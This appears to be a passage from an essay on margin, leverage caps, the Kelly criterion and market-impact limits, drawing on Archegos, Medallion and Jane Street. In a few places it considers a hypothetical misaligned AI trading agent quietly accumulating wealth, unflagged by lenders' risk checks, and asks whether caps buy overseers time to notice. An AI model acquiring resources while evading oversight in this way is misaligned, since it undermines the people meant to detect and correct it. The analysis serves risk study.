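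A swap on $100 million of shares with an initial margin of 7.5% requires $7.5 million from the client. If the shares rise by 150%, as ViacomCBS did in early 2021, the exposure becomes $250 million, and the $7.5 million covers only 3% of it. The client can also withdraw the $150 million gain. If it does, a fall of more than 3% before its next payment would cause a loss larger than the initial margin.

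Archegos's gains counted as equity but did not have to stay at Credit Suisse, so its overall leverage could fall while this cushion shrank. Archegos often left some of its gains there as excess margin, which gave the bank extra protection, but it withdrew $2.4 billion between March 11 and March 19, 2021.

Archegos paid an average margin of 20% on its swaps until 2019, when it asked for better terms and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to only 7.5%. At the time, the swaps were mainly bets on falling prices and partly offset the stocks Archegos held elsewhere at the bank. During 2020 they became mainly bets on rising prices, but the standard rate stayed the same. By September the average margin had fallen to 5.9%.

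Credit Suisse had the right to demand more initial margin on three days' notice. In February 2021 its credit risk staff proposed asking for another $1 billion. The division that dealt with Archegos objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos eventually agreed to $500 million, most of which came from excess margin the bank already held.

The bank also considered dynamic margin, which it would recalculate as prices, concentration and other risks changed. Applying the rules that already covered Archegos's ordinary stock account would have required another $3 billion in margin. The head of the in-house risk team asked for a more lenient version, which would have required about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal and cancelled three calls about it in the five business days before its default.

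### The collapse and the banks' losses

After the market closed on March 22, ViacomCBS announced a $3 billion share offering, and its stock fell. Archegos added about $2.6 billion of positions the next day to support prices, but its equity still dropped from $36.2 billion to $32.7 billion. On March 24, ViacomCBS priced the offering at $85 a share, and new US rules on foreign companies put pressure on Archegos's Chinese holdings. Archegos's equity fell to $16.9 billion that day and $9.2 billion the next.

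Archegos had lost about three quarters of its equity in three days and had almost no cash. It expected $10.7 billion of margin calls on March 25 and told its banks it could not meet the calls. By that evening its remaining equity was about 8% of its exposure. Archegos asked the banks to hold off while it sold its positions gradually. They refused, and Credit Suisse declared a default the next morning.

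Archegos's swap counterparties lost more than $10 billion in total, according to the CFTC (2022), the US derivatives regulator. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion. The required margin was too small to protect the banks, which could sell positions this large only at much lower prices.

The Department of Justice brought criminal charges, alleging that Hwang and three colleagues had lied to banks to obtain billions of dollars and used the money to inflate share prices. In July 2024 a jury convicted Hwang and his chief financial officer, Patrick Halligan, of fraud. Hwang was later sentenced to 18 years in prison and Halligan to eight, and both appealed, according to Reuters journalist Stempel. Archegos's former risk director cooperated with prosecutors and avoided prison. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Hwang had applied for a presidential pardon. He was free on bail pending appeal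 when the application became known, according to Finance News Network's *Hwang Seeks Presidential Pardon After Fraud Conviction*.

### Why losses trigger alarms and gains do not

A shortfall in equity triggers a margin call, but an account with far more equity than it needs faces no corresponding demand. Under Archegos's swaps, the bank could call for cash from Archegos when the share price fell, and Archegos could call for cash from the bank when the price rose.

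A Credit Suisse committee that included senior executives discussed Archegos in September 2020 and March 2021 but set no firm deadline for reducing the risk. By the second meeting, Archegos had about $20 billion of swap exposure at the bank, four times as much as the next-largest client. Yet the head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing about Archegos on March 24, when the bank was preparing a $2.7 billion margin call.

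Between 2012 and 2016, Credit Suisse raised its internal credit rating for Archegos by several steps, partly because Archegos's equity was growing. The bank lowered the rating in January 2021 over concerns about concentration, leverage and volatile performance, but more than doubled one of Archegos's risk limits at the same time.

That limit applied to potential exposure, an estimate of how much the bank could lose if the client defaulted, after counting the margin the client had posted. Another limit applied to the bank's losses in hypothetical market crashes. Both limits were fixed dollar amounts, and Archegos exceeded them. In August 2020 the bank's potential exposure to Archegos was just under $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. The previous month, the bank's estimated loss on Archegos in a crash had reached $828 million, against a limit of $250 million.

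The bank's staff had come to distrust the potential exposure figures after the calculation method changed. They switched to a milder scenario for the crash limit, but Archegos still exceeded the limit, which they later doubled to $500 million. People at the bank had therefore received warnings from outside the margin system well before the collapse, but they did not force Archegos to reduce its positions.

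These alarms measured the bank's possible loss, so a client with enough margin to cover the loss in each scenario could grow wealthier without setting them off. For the same reason, a lender's risk checks would be unlikely to flag a misaligned trading agent that made steady profits at low leverage.

### A charge based on stress tests

Some brokers act against accounts that meet margin requirements. Interactive Brokers' *Margin Requirements* describes a daily "exposure fee" for accounts that could lose more than their equity in a stress test. The broker simulates thousands of profit and loss scenarios for each client's portfolio, including price moves in both directions and changes in volatility. It charges the fee at its discretion, using a proprietary formula.

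The fee applies to a small percentage of accounts. Accounts with highly concentrated positions are more likely to be charged, and the broker found in tests that short positions in low-priced options create the largest exposures relative to the capital involved. The broker deducts the fee from the account's cash and can liquidate positions if the deduction leaves the account short of margin. Clients who pay the fee still owe the broker any debt left after a loss, because the fee does not insure them.

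The fee is only a partial exception to the pattern, because it depends on risk relative to equity. Suppose an account has $50,000 of equity and would lose $60,000 in the worst scenario. It could be charged the fee because it could end up owing $10,000. If the account earns $20,000 in cash and its positions stay the same, its $70,000 of equity covers the loss. Interactive Brokers tells clients that adding equity may reduce or eliminate the charge. A trader who instead uses the profit as margin for riskier positions may keep paying the fee.

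## How a leverage cap changes the speed of compounding

Because returns vary, more leverage speeds up a profitable account's growth only up to a point. Borrowing beyond that point slows growth, even if the trader has an edge. A cap below that point reduces the account's growth, while a cap at or above it only prevents excessive borrowing.

### Why the average return overstates growth

Suppose a $10,000 account gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next. Its average return is zero, but it ends with $7,500 because the loss applies to a larger sum than the gain did. The result is the same if the loss comes first. A gain of a fraction x and a loss of the same fraction multiply the account by (1 + x)(1 − x), or 1 − x², which is less than 1.

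Variation in returns slows compounding, and leverage makes this worse. If a stock rises by 25% and then falls by 25%, an owner without debt loses 6.25%. An account that keeps its leverage at 2 gains 50% and then loses 50%, ignoring interest, so it loses 25% overall. Doubling the leverage doubles each gain or loss but quadruples the overall loss. The average return on equity rises in proportion to leverage, while the slowdown from variation rises with the square of leverage, so at some level the slowdown outweighs the higher average return.

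### The Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing how much to bet so that money grows as fast as possible in the long run. It comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), a paper on communication theory. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private but sometimes inaccurate wire while bets are still open.

Suppose the wire is right 53% of the time and each bet pays even money. Betting everything every time gives the highest average wealth, 79% above the starting amount after ten bets, but the gambler has only about a 1 in 570 chance of having any money left. Kelly's gambler instead bets the same fraction of current wealth each time. Growth is fastest when that fraction equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which here is 6%.

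Edward Thorp, the mathematician who developed card counting in blackjack, applied the rule in casinos and then in financial markets, where he ran a hedge fund. His paper *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) works through the same 53% bet. A gambler who bets 6% of their money each time takes about 385 bets to double it. One who regularly bets more than about 12% will eventually lose almost everything, even though every bet is favourable.

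Kelly's theory applies only if the gambler can reinvest profits. Kelly gave the counterexample of a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return, because a loss does not reduce what he can bet the next week. A fixed limit on exposure puts a successful trader in a similar position, but a leverage cap still lets the trader reinvest profits.

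### Growth at a given leverage

For a trader in securities, let *m* be the edge per year (not the margin fraction, as it was earlier) and let *s* be the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of yearly returns. At leverage ℓ, the account's long-run growth rate above the interest rate is:

g = ℓm − ½ℓ²s²

The formula follows from the earlier recursion, in which equity is multiplied each period by 1 + x, where x = i + ℓ(r − i). Compounding multiplies these factors together, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms. When x is small, ln(1 + x) is approximately x − ½x². Over short periods, x averages i + ℓm and ½x² averages ½ℓ²s². The difference between these averages, minus the interest rate i, is g.

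Growth g is highest where its derivative with respect to leverage, m − ℓs², is zero. The best leverage is therefore m/s², which gives growth of m²/(2s²). Growth falls to zero when ℓm equals ½ℓ²s², which happens at 2m/s², twice the best leverage. Above that, the account does worse in the long run than cash earning interest.

The curve is symmetrical around its peak. At c times the best leverage, growth is c(2 − c) times its maximum. A trader therefore gets 75% of the maximum growth by using either half or one and a half times the best leverage, but the higher leverage brings three times the volatility.

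The formula assumes that *m* and *s* are constant, that prices never jump and that the trader adjusts the position continuously. It also assumes no taxes, trading costs or price impact, and a single interest rate for borrowing and lending.

Thorp also states that if a gambler keeps betting a fixed fraction of their money and the long-run growth rate is positive, their wealth will, with probability one, eventually exceed any chosen amount and stay above it. A leverage cap therefore sets no maximum on wealth, even when returns are uneven, as long as the long-run growth rate under the cap is positive and the edge lasts.

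### Case one: an edge of 8% and volatility of 20%

With an edge of 8% and volatility of 20%, the best leverage is 0.08/0.04, or 2. The table shows the median outcome for $10,000 over ten years, ignoring interest. Growth rates are continuously compounded, so 8% a year multiplies the account by about 2.2 in ten years.

| Leverage | Growth per year | Median after 10 years | Average after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
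| 1 | 6% | $18,200 | $22,300 |
| 2 | 8% | $22,300 | $49,500 |
| 3 | 6% | $18,200 | $110,000 |
| 4 | 0% | $10,000 | $245,000 |
| 6 | −24% | $900 | $1.2 million |

The average keeps rising with leverage because a few very lucky accounts pull it up. At leverage of 6, only about one account in four would be worth more than $10,000 after ten years.

A 2:1 cap costs a careful trader nothing in this case, because they would choose leverage of 2 anyway. An overconfident trader who believes the edge is 24% will calculate that the best leverage is 6 and, without a cap, will probably lose most of the account. The cap limits them to 2, which raises their median result from $900 to $22,300. If an AI agent tended to borrow too much, a leverage cap would likewise help it accumulate money.

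These figures are fairly close to those for the US stock market. For the S&P 500 index of large US companies, Thorp roughly estimated a total return of 11%, interest of 6% and volatility of 15%, which gives an edge of 5% and a best leverage of about 2.2. A 2:1 cap lowers the growth rate, including interest, only from 11.6% to 11.5%. If the investor pays 8% to borrow instead of 6%, the best leverage falls to 1.33 and the cap has no effect.

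In general, a cap of L slows a well-informed trader only if the edge is greater than L × s², where s is volatility. Under a 2:1 cap, the edge must exceed 8% when volatility is 20%, but only 2% when volatility is 10%. A leverage cap therefore mainly restrains strategies with small, reliable returns, such as buying one security and shorting a similar one.

### Case two: an edge of 20% and volatility of 10%

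With an edge of 20% and volatility of 10%, the best leverage is 0.20/0.01, or 20. The expected time to reach a goal is the natural logarithm of the required multiple divided by the growth rate. Growing from $10,000 to $1 billion takes a multiple of 100,000, whose natural logarithm is about 11.5. The table again ignores interest. Its last column shows the chance that the account ever falls to half its starting value, calculated with another of Thorp's formulas.

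| Leverage | Growth per year | Years to reach $1 billion | Chance of ever halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 59 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 38% | 30 | about 1 in 520,000 |
| 4 | 72% | 16 | 1 in 512 |
| 10 | 150% | 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 20 | 200% | 6 | 1 in 2 |

With leverage capped at 2:1, the account would reach $1 billion about 24 years later than with the best leverage. This delay is a real restraint because it gives the account owner, the developers and regulators more time to notice a misaligned agent and act. But the account could keep growing under the cap, and at the same growth rate it would go from $1 billion to $10 billion in about six years. In practice, the agent's edge would shrink as the account grew large enough to move prices.

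The cap also makes growth much more reliable. In the model, an account with leverage of 20 has about an even chance of losing half its starting value at some point, while an account with leverage of 2 has almost no chance of doing so.

The time gained depends on the account's starting balance. From $10 million, the account would reach $1 billion in about 12 years under a 2:1 cap and in a little over 2 years at 20:1 leverage, a difference of only about 10 years.

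Traders can also partly offset the cap by choosing riskier assets, because the cap limits leverage but not volatility. If a trader finds assets with an edge of 40% and volatility of 20%, both double the original figures, the account grows at 72% a year at leverage of 2. This matches the original strategy's growth at leverage of 4 and shortens the wait for $1 billion from 30 years to 16.

An edge twice the volatility is rare, but some traders have come close to it over long periods. Thorp wrote in 1998 that his investment partnership and its successors had returned about 20% a year for more than 28 years, with a standard deviation of about 6%. Subtracting the 6% interest rate he used for the S&P 500 leaves 14%, a little more than twice the volatility. The 20% return includes the effect of any borrowing by the funds. At that rate, $10,000 would have become about $1.8 million over the period,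 before tax.

### Errors in the estimated edge

The formula requires the true edge, but a trader has only an estimate. Suppose the trader in case one estimates an edge of 8% and so uses leverage of 2, but the true edge is 4%. That leverage is twice the best level for the true edge, so the account grows no faster than the interest rate. If the true edge were 12%, the same leverage would still produce growth of 16%, compared with a maximum of 18%. Either error lowers growth by two percentage points a year, but overestimating the edge removes all the growth above the interest rate.

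Thorp expected estimates for stocks to be too high more often than too low. A strategy may have worked in past data partly by chance, and a strategy that does work attracts other investors, whose money reduces its returns.

He cites a 1997 analysis of a company's portfolio by his colleague Art Quaife, who used 63 months of data on Berkshire Hathaway (Warren Buffett's company), a small biotechnology firm and the S&P 500. Without a borrowing limit, the best portfolio had leverage of about 20 and an estimated growth rate of 210% a year. With a 50% margin requirement, growth was 62%, and without borrowing it was 36%.

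In the calculation, the margin rule removed most of the growth. But Thorp wrote that choosing the portfolio with unlimited borrowing would be foolish, partly because the data came from the greatest bull market in history. When Quaife used more cautious estimates, growth with a 50% margin requirement fell from 62% to 19%. A leverage cap probably reduces growth much less than a calculation based on recent returns suggests.

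### Sudden price moves

Large moves are much more common in real markets than in the model, which statisticians call fat tails. In October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by about 23% in one day. With a yearly volatility of 15%, a typical daily move is a little under 1%, so a fall that large would practically never happen under the model.

If prices suddenly fall 23%, an account with leverage of 2 loses 46% of its equity, and its leverage jumps to about 2.85 before the trader can sell anything. Thorp considered how such jumps would affect an investment in Berkshire Hathaway, assuming an edge of 14% and volatility of 15%. The formula gives a best leverage of 6.2, which would multiply the median account by 2.86 million over 30 years, compared with 6,974 at leverage of 2 and 288 without borrowing. But he called leverage of 6.2 inadvisable because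 prices can jump. A fall of 23% at that leverage would wipe out the account and leave a debt equal to 43% of its previous equity.

Case two is even more fragile, because at 20:1 leverage the six-year path to $1 billion depends on avoiding any sudden fall of 5% or more. A sensible trader would use much less leverage even if the rules allowed 20:1. If that trader would use no more than 4:1, a 2:1 cap delays reaching $1 billion by about 14 years instead of 24.

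### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that maximising growth is not the right aim for everyone. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011; first published in 1971), he accepted that someone who follows the Kelly criterion for long enough will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a different strategy. But he denied that this makes it the best strategy for any finite number of bets, however large. A person may care more about avoiding rare bad outcomes, or about the size of rare good ones, than about the most likely result.

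*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes Samuelson's example of three investors. Each can divide their money between cash and a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to lose three quarters of its value. Dick follows the Kelly criterion and puts half his money in the stock. Harriet, who dislikes risk more, invests two ninths, and Tom, who likes risk more, invests everything. Tom's money has no long-run growth, because one good result and one bad one return him to where he started, but his average return is the highest of the three. Each investor makes the best choice for their own tastes.

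Ziemba, a finance professor who has used the Kelly criterion in his own trading and betting, agrees that it can lead to heavy losses even after many favourable bets. He cites a simulation in which a gambler following the criterion starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. In the worst of 1,000 runs, the gambler finishes with $18.

Some people's choices seem to depend on whether their gains compound. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants' choices came close to the Kelly criterion when each result multiplied their wealth. When results added or subtracted fixed amounts, participants moved towards maximising their average result. Evidence of how people choose doesn't answer Samuelson's objection, which was about how they should choose.

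A misaligned agent might also have an aim other than growth, such as obtaining a set sum by a deadline. Thorp gives the extreme example of a gambler who must multiply their money by 1,024 in ten even-money bets, and who can succeed only by betting everything each time. A leverage cap could restrain an agent with a deadline more than one without, because the agent may not have time to make up for slower growth.

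An account can become very large without growing at the fastest possible rate, so Samuelson's objection does not mean that a leverage cap limits wealth.

### Fractional Kelly

The usual reply to all three objections is fractional Kelly, using only part of the leverage the formula recommends, most commonly half. If the true edge is half the estimate, half Kelly is the best leverage. If the estimate is correct, half Kelly gives up a quarter of the growth but reduces the chance of ever losing half the starting capital from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8. Thorp found that most gamblers and investors strongly preferred this tradeoff.

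The simulation that Ziemba cites compares the two approaches over 1,000 runs, starting from $1,000.

| Result after 700 bets | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that finished above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that finished above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Half Kelly made a profit more often but almost never produced a very large fortune. It also doesn't remove the danger of sudden price moves. In case two, it still means leverage of 10, so a sudden 10% fall would wipe out the account.

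A trader who follows half Kelly in case one never borrows, so a 2:1 cap has no effect. In case two, the same approach would take nearly 8 years to turn $10,000 into $1 billion without the cap, and the cap would add about 23 years.

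## How market size limits trading profits

The growth formula assumes that a trader can buy or sell any amount at the current price. Large traders can't, because their buying pushes the price up and their selling pushes it down. This price impact grows with the account, so a strategy that earns 20% a year on $1 million may lose money on $2 billion.

### The square-root law

At any moment, only a small part of a company's stock is for sale near the current price. A fund that wants a lot of it therefore splits its purchase into small "child orders" and sends them to the market over hours or days. Researchers call the whole purchase a metaorder. Its average effect on the price approximately follows the square-root law:

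I = c × σ × √(q/V)

Here I is the percentage change in the price by the end of the metaorder, q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the total number of shares traded in a day, σ is the stock's daily volatility, and c is a constant estimated from data.

For a stock with daily volatility of 2% and a c of 0.7, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by 0.14%, and buying 4% raises it by 0.28%. Buying four times as many shares moves the price only twice as far. In the economist Albert Kyle's classic theory, impact is proportional to order size, so buying four times as many would move the price four times as far.

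The buyer pays less than the full 0.14% on the early shares, because the price has hardly moved when the first child orders go through. If the price climbs along the square-root curve during the purchase, the average extra cost per share is two-thirds of I. The total extra cost is that average multiplied by q, so it grows in proportion to q^1.5.

### Evidence for the law

*Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) tested the law across the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that it held from stock to stock. Earlier studies of other markets had mostly estimated an exponent close to one half. For very small orders, impact is roughly linear in order size, as in Kyle's theory.

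Such tests normally need records of who placed each order, which are hard to get. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) instead grouped anonymous trades into artificial metaorders, as if a small number of traders had made them. In futures on the Eurostoxx index from 2016 to 2018, the law held across a 10,000-fold range of sizes, and stocks in Paris gave similar results. When the researchers randomly relabelled purchases and sales, the impact disappeared, so the pattern does not come from volatility alone.

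Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, used a similar approach for Apple stock and found that a square-root curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a logarithm. The test is weaker than the Tokyo survey because it covers one stock and fixes the exponent at one half instead of estimating it. The constant c is also uncertain, since it was 0.69 before a correction for bias and 0.34 after it.

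Researchers still don't agree on why the law holds, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025). One possibility is that other traders see heavy buying, suspect the buyer knows something and raise their prices. Another is that orders move the price mechanically, regardless of what anyone knows.

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence for the mechanical explanation, also from Tokyo. The impact of each child order grew with the square root of its size, then faded in inverse proportion to the square root of the time since the trade. When a trader sends equal child orders at a steady rate, the fading impacts of n orders add up to an amount proportional to √n times the square root of each order's size, which equals the square root of the metaorder's total size. If this explanation is right, a trader can't avoid price impact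 by hiding its reasons for trading.

### The capacity of a strategy

Let Q be the capital in a strategy and *a* its edge before price impact. If the strategy sends orders in proportion to its capital, its yearly profit above interest is:

profit = aQ − kQ^1.5

The constant k depends on how often the strategy trades and how active its markets are. Suppose a strategy holds $100 million of stocks with a combined daily volume of $10 billion, spread in proportion to each stock's volume. With the same volatility and c as before, trading the whole portfolio once costs about 0.093% of its value. If the strategy replaces its holdings every two weeks, it makes 52 such trades a year, half of them sales and half purchases, and loses about 5% a year to price impact.

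Each additional dollar of capital adds a − 1.5k√Q to profit. This falls to zero when √Q = 2a/3k, so the strategy's capacity, the capital beyond which its total profit stops rising, is:

Q = (2a/3k)²

At capacity, price impact costs k√Q, or two-thirds of the edge. The strategy keeps the remaining third, for a profit of aQ/3.

The table uses an edge of 20% and an impact cost of 5% at $100 million. The last column shows what one more dollar would earn.

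| Capital | Impact cost | Return above interest | Profit per year | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.6% | 18.4% | $1.8 million | 17.6% |
| $100 million | 5% | 15% | $15 million | 12.5% |
| $400 million | 10% | 10% | $40 million | 5% |
| $711 million | 13.3% | 6.7% | $47.4 million | 0% |
| $1 billion | 15.8% | 4.2% | $41.9 million | −3.7% |
| $1.6 billion | 20% | 0% | $0 | −10% |

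The strategy still returns 4.2% on average at $1 billion, so a trader who looks only at the average could miss that the last $289 million reduced the profit.

Capacity is much higher under the square-root law than under Kyle's linear impact. If impact were proportional to size and still cost 5% at $100 million, capacity would be only $200 million and the maximum profit would be $20 million a year.

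Capacity is sensitive to its inputs. Trading twice as often doubles k and reduces capacity to a quarter. Vasaikar's two estimates of c differ by a factor of two, so the capacities they imply differ by a factor of four. Doubling the edge to 40% raises capacity fourfold, to $2.8 billion, and the maximum profit eightfold, to $379 million a year. A more capable agent would therefore have a much higher profit ceiling, even in the same markets.

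Borrowing does not raise capacity, because an order's effect on prices depends on its size, not on how the trader funds it. With leverage of 2, an account needs about $356 million of equity to reach $711 million of exposure. A leverage cap affects how soon the account reaches capacity, but not the capacity itself.

### Wealth beyond capacity

A trader with more than $711 million can keep $711 million in the strategy and invest the rest elsewhere. The strategy then adds a fixed $47.4 million a year, and everything the trader owns also earns an ordinary return. If that return is 4%, $711 million becomes about $1.6 billion after 10 years, $3 billion after 20 and $5 billion after 30. Yearly growth falls from nearly 11% to about 5% over those 30 years and continues to fall toward 4%.

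The ceiling therefore limits the profit from the edge, but the trader's wealth can exceed it. The ceiling works much like a fixed limit on exposure.

A trader who can earn more than interest elsewhere should stop adding money to the strategy sooner. If an ordinary stock index fund returns 5% more than interest, the trader should put only $400 million in the strategy, because the next dollar would earn no more there than in the fund. Beyond that, the trader's wealth grows at roughly the same rate as any other investor's.

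Price impact can also make a trader look richer, as it did for Archegos, but selling the positions reverses much of the gain.

### Returns to scale in mutual funds

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, modeled the same effect in mutual funds, which pool money from the public. In their model, some managers have real skill, but each earns a lower return as the fund grows. Investors see good results and add money until the expected return, after fees, is no better than that of an index fund. The manager keeps the value of the skill by collecting fees on a larger fund.

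The model explains why past winners often stop beating the market even if their managers are skilled. The manager can also put any money beyond the strategy's best size into an index, just as the trader with more than $711 million can.

In *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015) tested whether returns fall as funds grow, using data on 3,126 US stock funds from 1979 to 2011. Simply comparing large and small funds is misleading, because skilled managers attract more money and so tend to run larger funds. Comparing each fund with itself over time creates another bias, because good returns make a fund bigger. The researchers developed a method to avoid both problems.

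One study found strong evidence that funds do worse as the whole industry grows. When actively managed funds' share of the stock market rose by one percentage point, a typical fund's annual return fell by roughly 0.4 percentage points. The estimated effect of a fund's own size was also negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Later studies disagree about that second effect. Zhu (2018), in *Informative Fund Size, Managerial Skill, and Investor Rationality*, revised the method and found clear evidence that a fund's own growth reduces its returns. Reuter and Zitzewitz, in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, compared funds just above and below the cut-offs for Morningstar's star ratings. Those just above attract more money for reasons that have little to do with skill, yet their later returns were hardly any worse.

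The effect may be weak partly because managers adapt before their returns suffer. In *Fund Tradeoffs* (2020), Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor found that larger funds hold portfolios that are easier to trade and differ less from the market. Most mutual funds also trade far less often than the strategy in the example, which gives them more room to grow. The evidence is therefore stronger for crowding among many funds than for a sharp limit on any single fund.

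### Medallion and Jane Street

Medallion, a fund run by the US firm Renaissance Technologies, is the best-known case of a trading firm limiting its own size. Its founder, Jim Simons, believed that its algorithms would stop working if the fund became too large. According to Fortune (2024), he stopped taking new money from clients in 1993 and removed outside investors in 2005. The fund returned its profits every year, which kept it at around $10 billion.

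In 2020 Renaissance's Medallion fund gained 76%, which would be $7.6 billion on $10 billion. The firm's funds for outside investors had double-digit losses that year. The gap suggests that even Renaissance couldn't extend its best strategies to all the money it managed, although the funds for outside investors also traded differently.

If a $10 billion fund reinvested all its profits and kept earning 30% a year, it would have an implausible $1.9 trillion after 20 years. Paying out profits limits the fund's size but not its owners' wealth, because they can invest the money elsewhere.

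Other firms have changed their minds about how much capital they can use. The hedge fund firm DE Shaw returned profits for years to stop its funds from growing too large. It suspended the practice after its two main funds gained an estimated 18.5% and 28.2% in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw pauses cash returns despite double-digit gains in 2025*.

Jane Street, a US trading firm, has kept much more of its profit in the business. It is mainly a market maker, continually offering to buy and sell securities and earning small margins on many trades. Global Trading's *Jane Street took 10% of US equity market in 2024* reports that the owners' equity rose from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $29.9 billion at the end of 2024, average growth of 51% a year. That was 74% of the firm's trading capital, which implies a total of about $40 billion.

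The growth came from profit, because the firm borrows but has taken no outside investment. In 2024 its equity rose by $8.6 billion, equal to 42% of that year's net trading revenue. S&P Global Ratings' *Jane Street Group LLC 'BB' Ratings Affirmed Following New Notes Issuance* (2025) noted that the firm's risk-weighted assets, a measure of its positions adjusted for their risk, had grown faster than its equity. Retained profit was supporting larger positions, as it does in a margin account.

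Jane Street's revenue has kept pace with its equity so far. Revenue was $10.6 billion in 2023 (The Star, *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul*, 2024), $20.5 billion in 2024 and $39.6 billion in 2025. For each dollar of equity at the start of the year, the firm earned about $0.96 of revenue in 2024 and $1.32 in 2025. If it were close to capacity, revenue per dollar of equity would probably have fallen.

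The comparison is imperfect because revenue includes gains on long-term investments. In the third quarter of 2025, private holdings added about $830 million, mostly from a stake in the AI company Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). Volatile markets also raised revenue.

The firm has probably avoided a ceiling on its profits by doing more kinds of trading. Its share of North American stock trading was about 10% in both 2023 and 2024, while its revenue nearly doubled. Sen reported for Reuters in May 2026 that the firm had direct access to more than 200 trading venues and had profited from strategies that hold positions for minutes to days. Sen also described an operation that holds them for weeks or months. Slower strategies trade less often, so each can use more capital. Its methods remain in dispute in at least one market,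 India, where the regulator accused it of manipulation.

Long-term bets also brought new risks. In July 2026, Jane Street lost about $15 billion, its first monthly loss in about a decade (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). According to eFinancialCareers, up to $7 billion of the loss came from its stake in Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that had faced margin calls. Meanwhile, a Jane Street partner wrote that the firm's short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever".

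Even so, Jane Street had already earned more than $40 billion in net trading revenue by mid-August 2026, more than in all of 2025, and its trading capital was still well up on the year. Medallion's $10 billion shows that a very profitable strategy can have a low capacity, but a firm with many strategies, like Jane Street, can keep putting much larger profits to use.

### Competition between learning traders

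A strategy's capacity also depends on who else is trading. If several traders act on the same signal, their combined orders move the price, and each earns less. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, studied this problem with AI traders in a simulated market.

The researchers based the market on ten US stocks and on records of large investors' holdings from 1982 to 2021. One, two or five AI traders each chose how to split their money between a stock and a safe asset, and they could not borrow or sell short. Each learned by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and adjusting its behaviour according to the returns. The researchers compared the AI traders with ideal traders who knew exactly how the market worked and how their own orders would affect prices.

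The table shows average returns per period, including interest on the safe asset. The figures for the AI traders are calculated from the gaps that Gufler and colleagues report.

| Traders' combined wealth, as a share of the stock's market value | One ideal trader | One AI trader | Five ideal traders | Five AI traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
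| 10% | 2.2% | about 0% | 1.2% | −1.8% |

An ideal trader with ten times as much money earned less than half the return but still made 4.7 times as much profit. A single AI trader with the larger amount made almost nothing. It had learned to trade less aggressively as its portfolio grew, but not by enough, and mistakes of a given size cost more in a large portfolio.

Competition reduced returns even for ideal traders, because each allowed for its own price impact but not for the cost it imposed on the others. The AI traders also placed random orders while learning, to see what would happen, and those orders moved prices for reasons unrelated to the stock's prospects. Every other AI trader then learned from distorted returns, an effect Gufler and colleagues call a learning externality.

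Researchers trained one AI trader alongside ideal traders and another alongside AI traders that were still learning, then tested both against the same opponents. The trader with ideal training partners earned more in every setting, and the difference reached 2.8% per period with five traders and 10% of the stock's value.

The externality looks less important in a separate breakdown of the gap between AI and ideal traders, which was about 3 percentage points in that same setting. Nearly 3 points came from the AI trader's failure to find the best strategy even when its opponents had stopped experimenting, and 1 point came from noise from other traders' learning. Facing imperfect opponents offset about 0.9 points, since a trader who responded perfectly to the AI traders would have earned more than one surrounded by ideal traders.

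That last result matters for an unusually capable agent because weak AI competitors would leave it more profit than strong ones would, and it could profit from their mistakes. The experiment used simple agents that started with no knowledge of markets. Current AI agents start with far more knowledge, so they may need less random experimentation, but they can still crowd into the same trades.

### Market selection

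Economists have long argued that markets move money from people with poor forecasts to people with good ones, until the good forecasters largely set prices. This idea is called the market selection hypothesis. In *Evolution and Market Behavior*, Blume and Easley (1992) worked out when it holds for traders who save the same share of their wealth. Among these traders, the one whose investments give the highest expected logarithmic growth eventually owns almost everything. A trader with accurate beliefs about the odds achieves that growth by following the Kelly criterion.

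Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in each round. Trader A knows this, while everyone else believes the chance is 50%. All of them follow the Kelly criterion, and A starts with 1% of the money. The price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so the ticket initially costs 50.1 cents.

At that price, A's money grows by about 2% a round. A typically owns half of all the money after about 228 rounds and 99% after another 228. But as A, the better forecaster, gets richer, A's beliefs make up more of the price, which shrinks A's edge. Growth falls to 0.5% a round when A owns half the money and to 0.02% when A owns 90%. A can never own more than all the money in the market.

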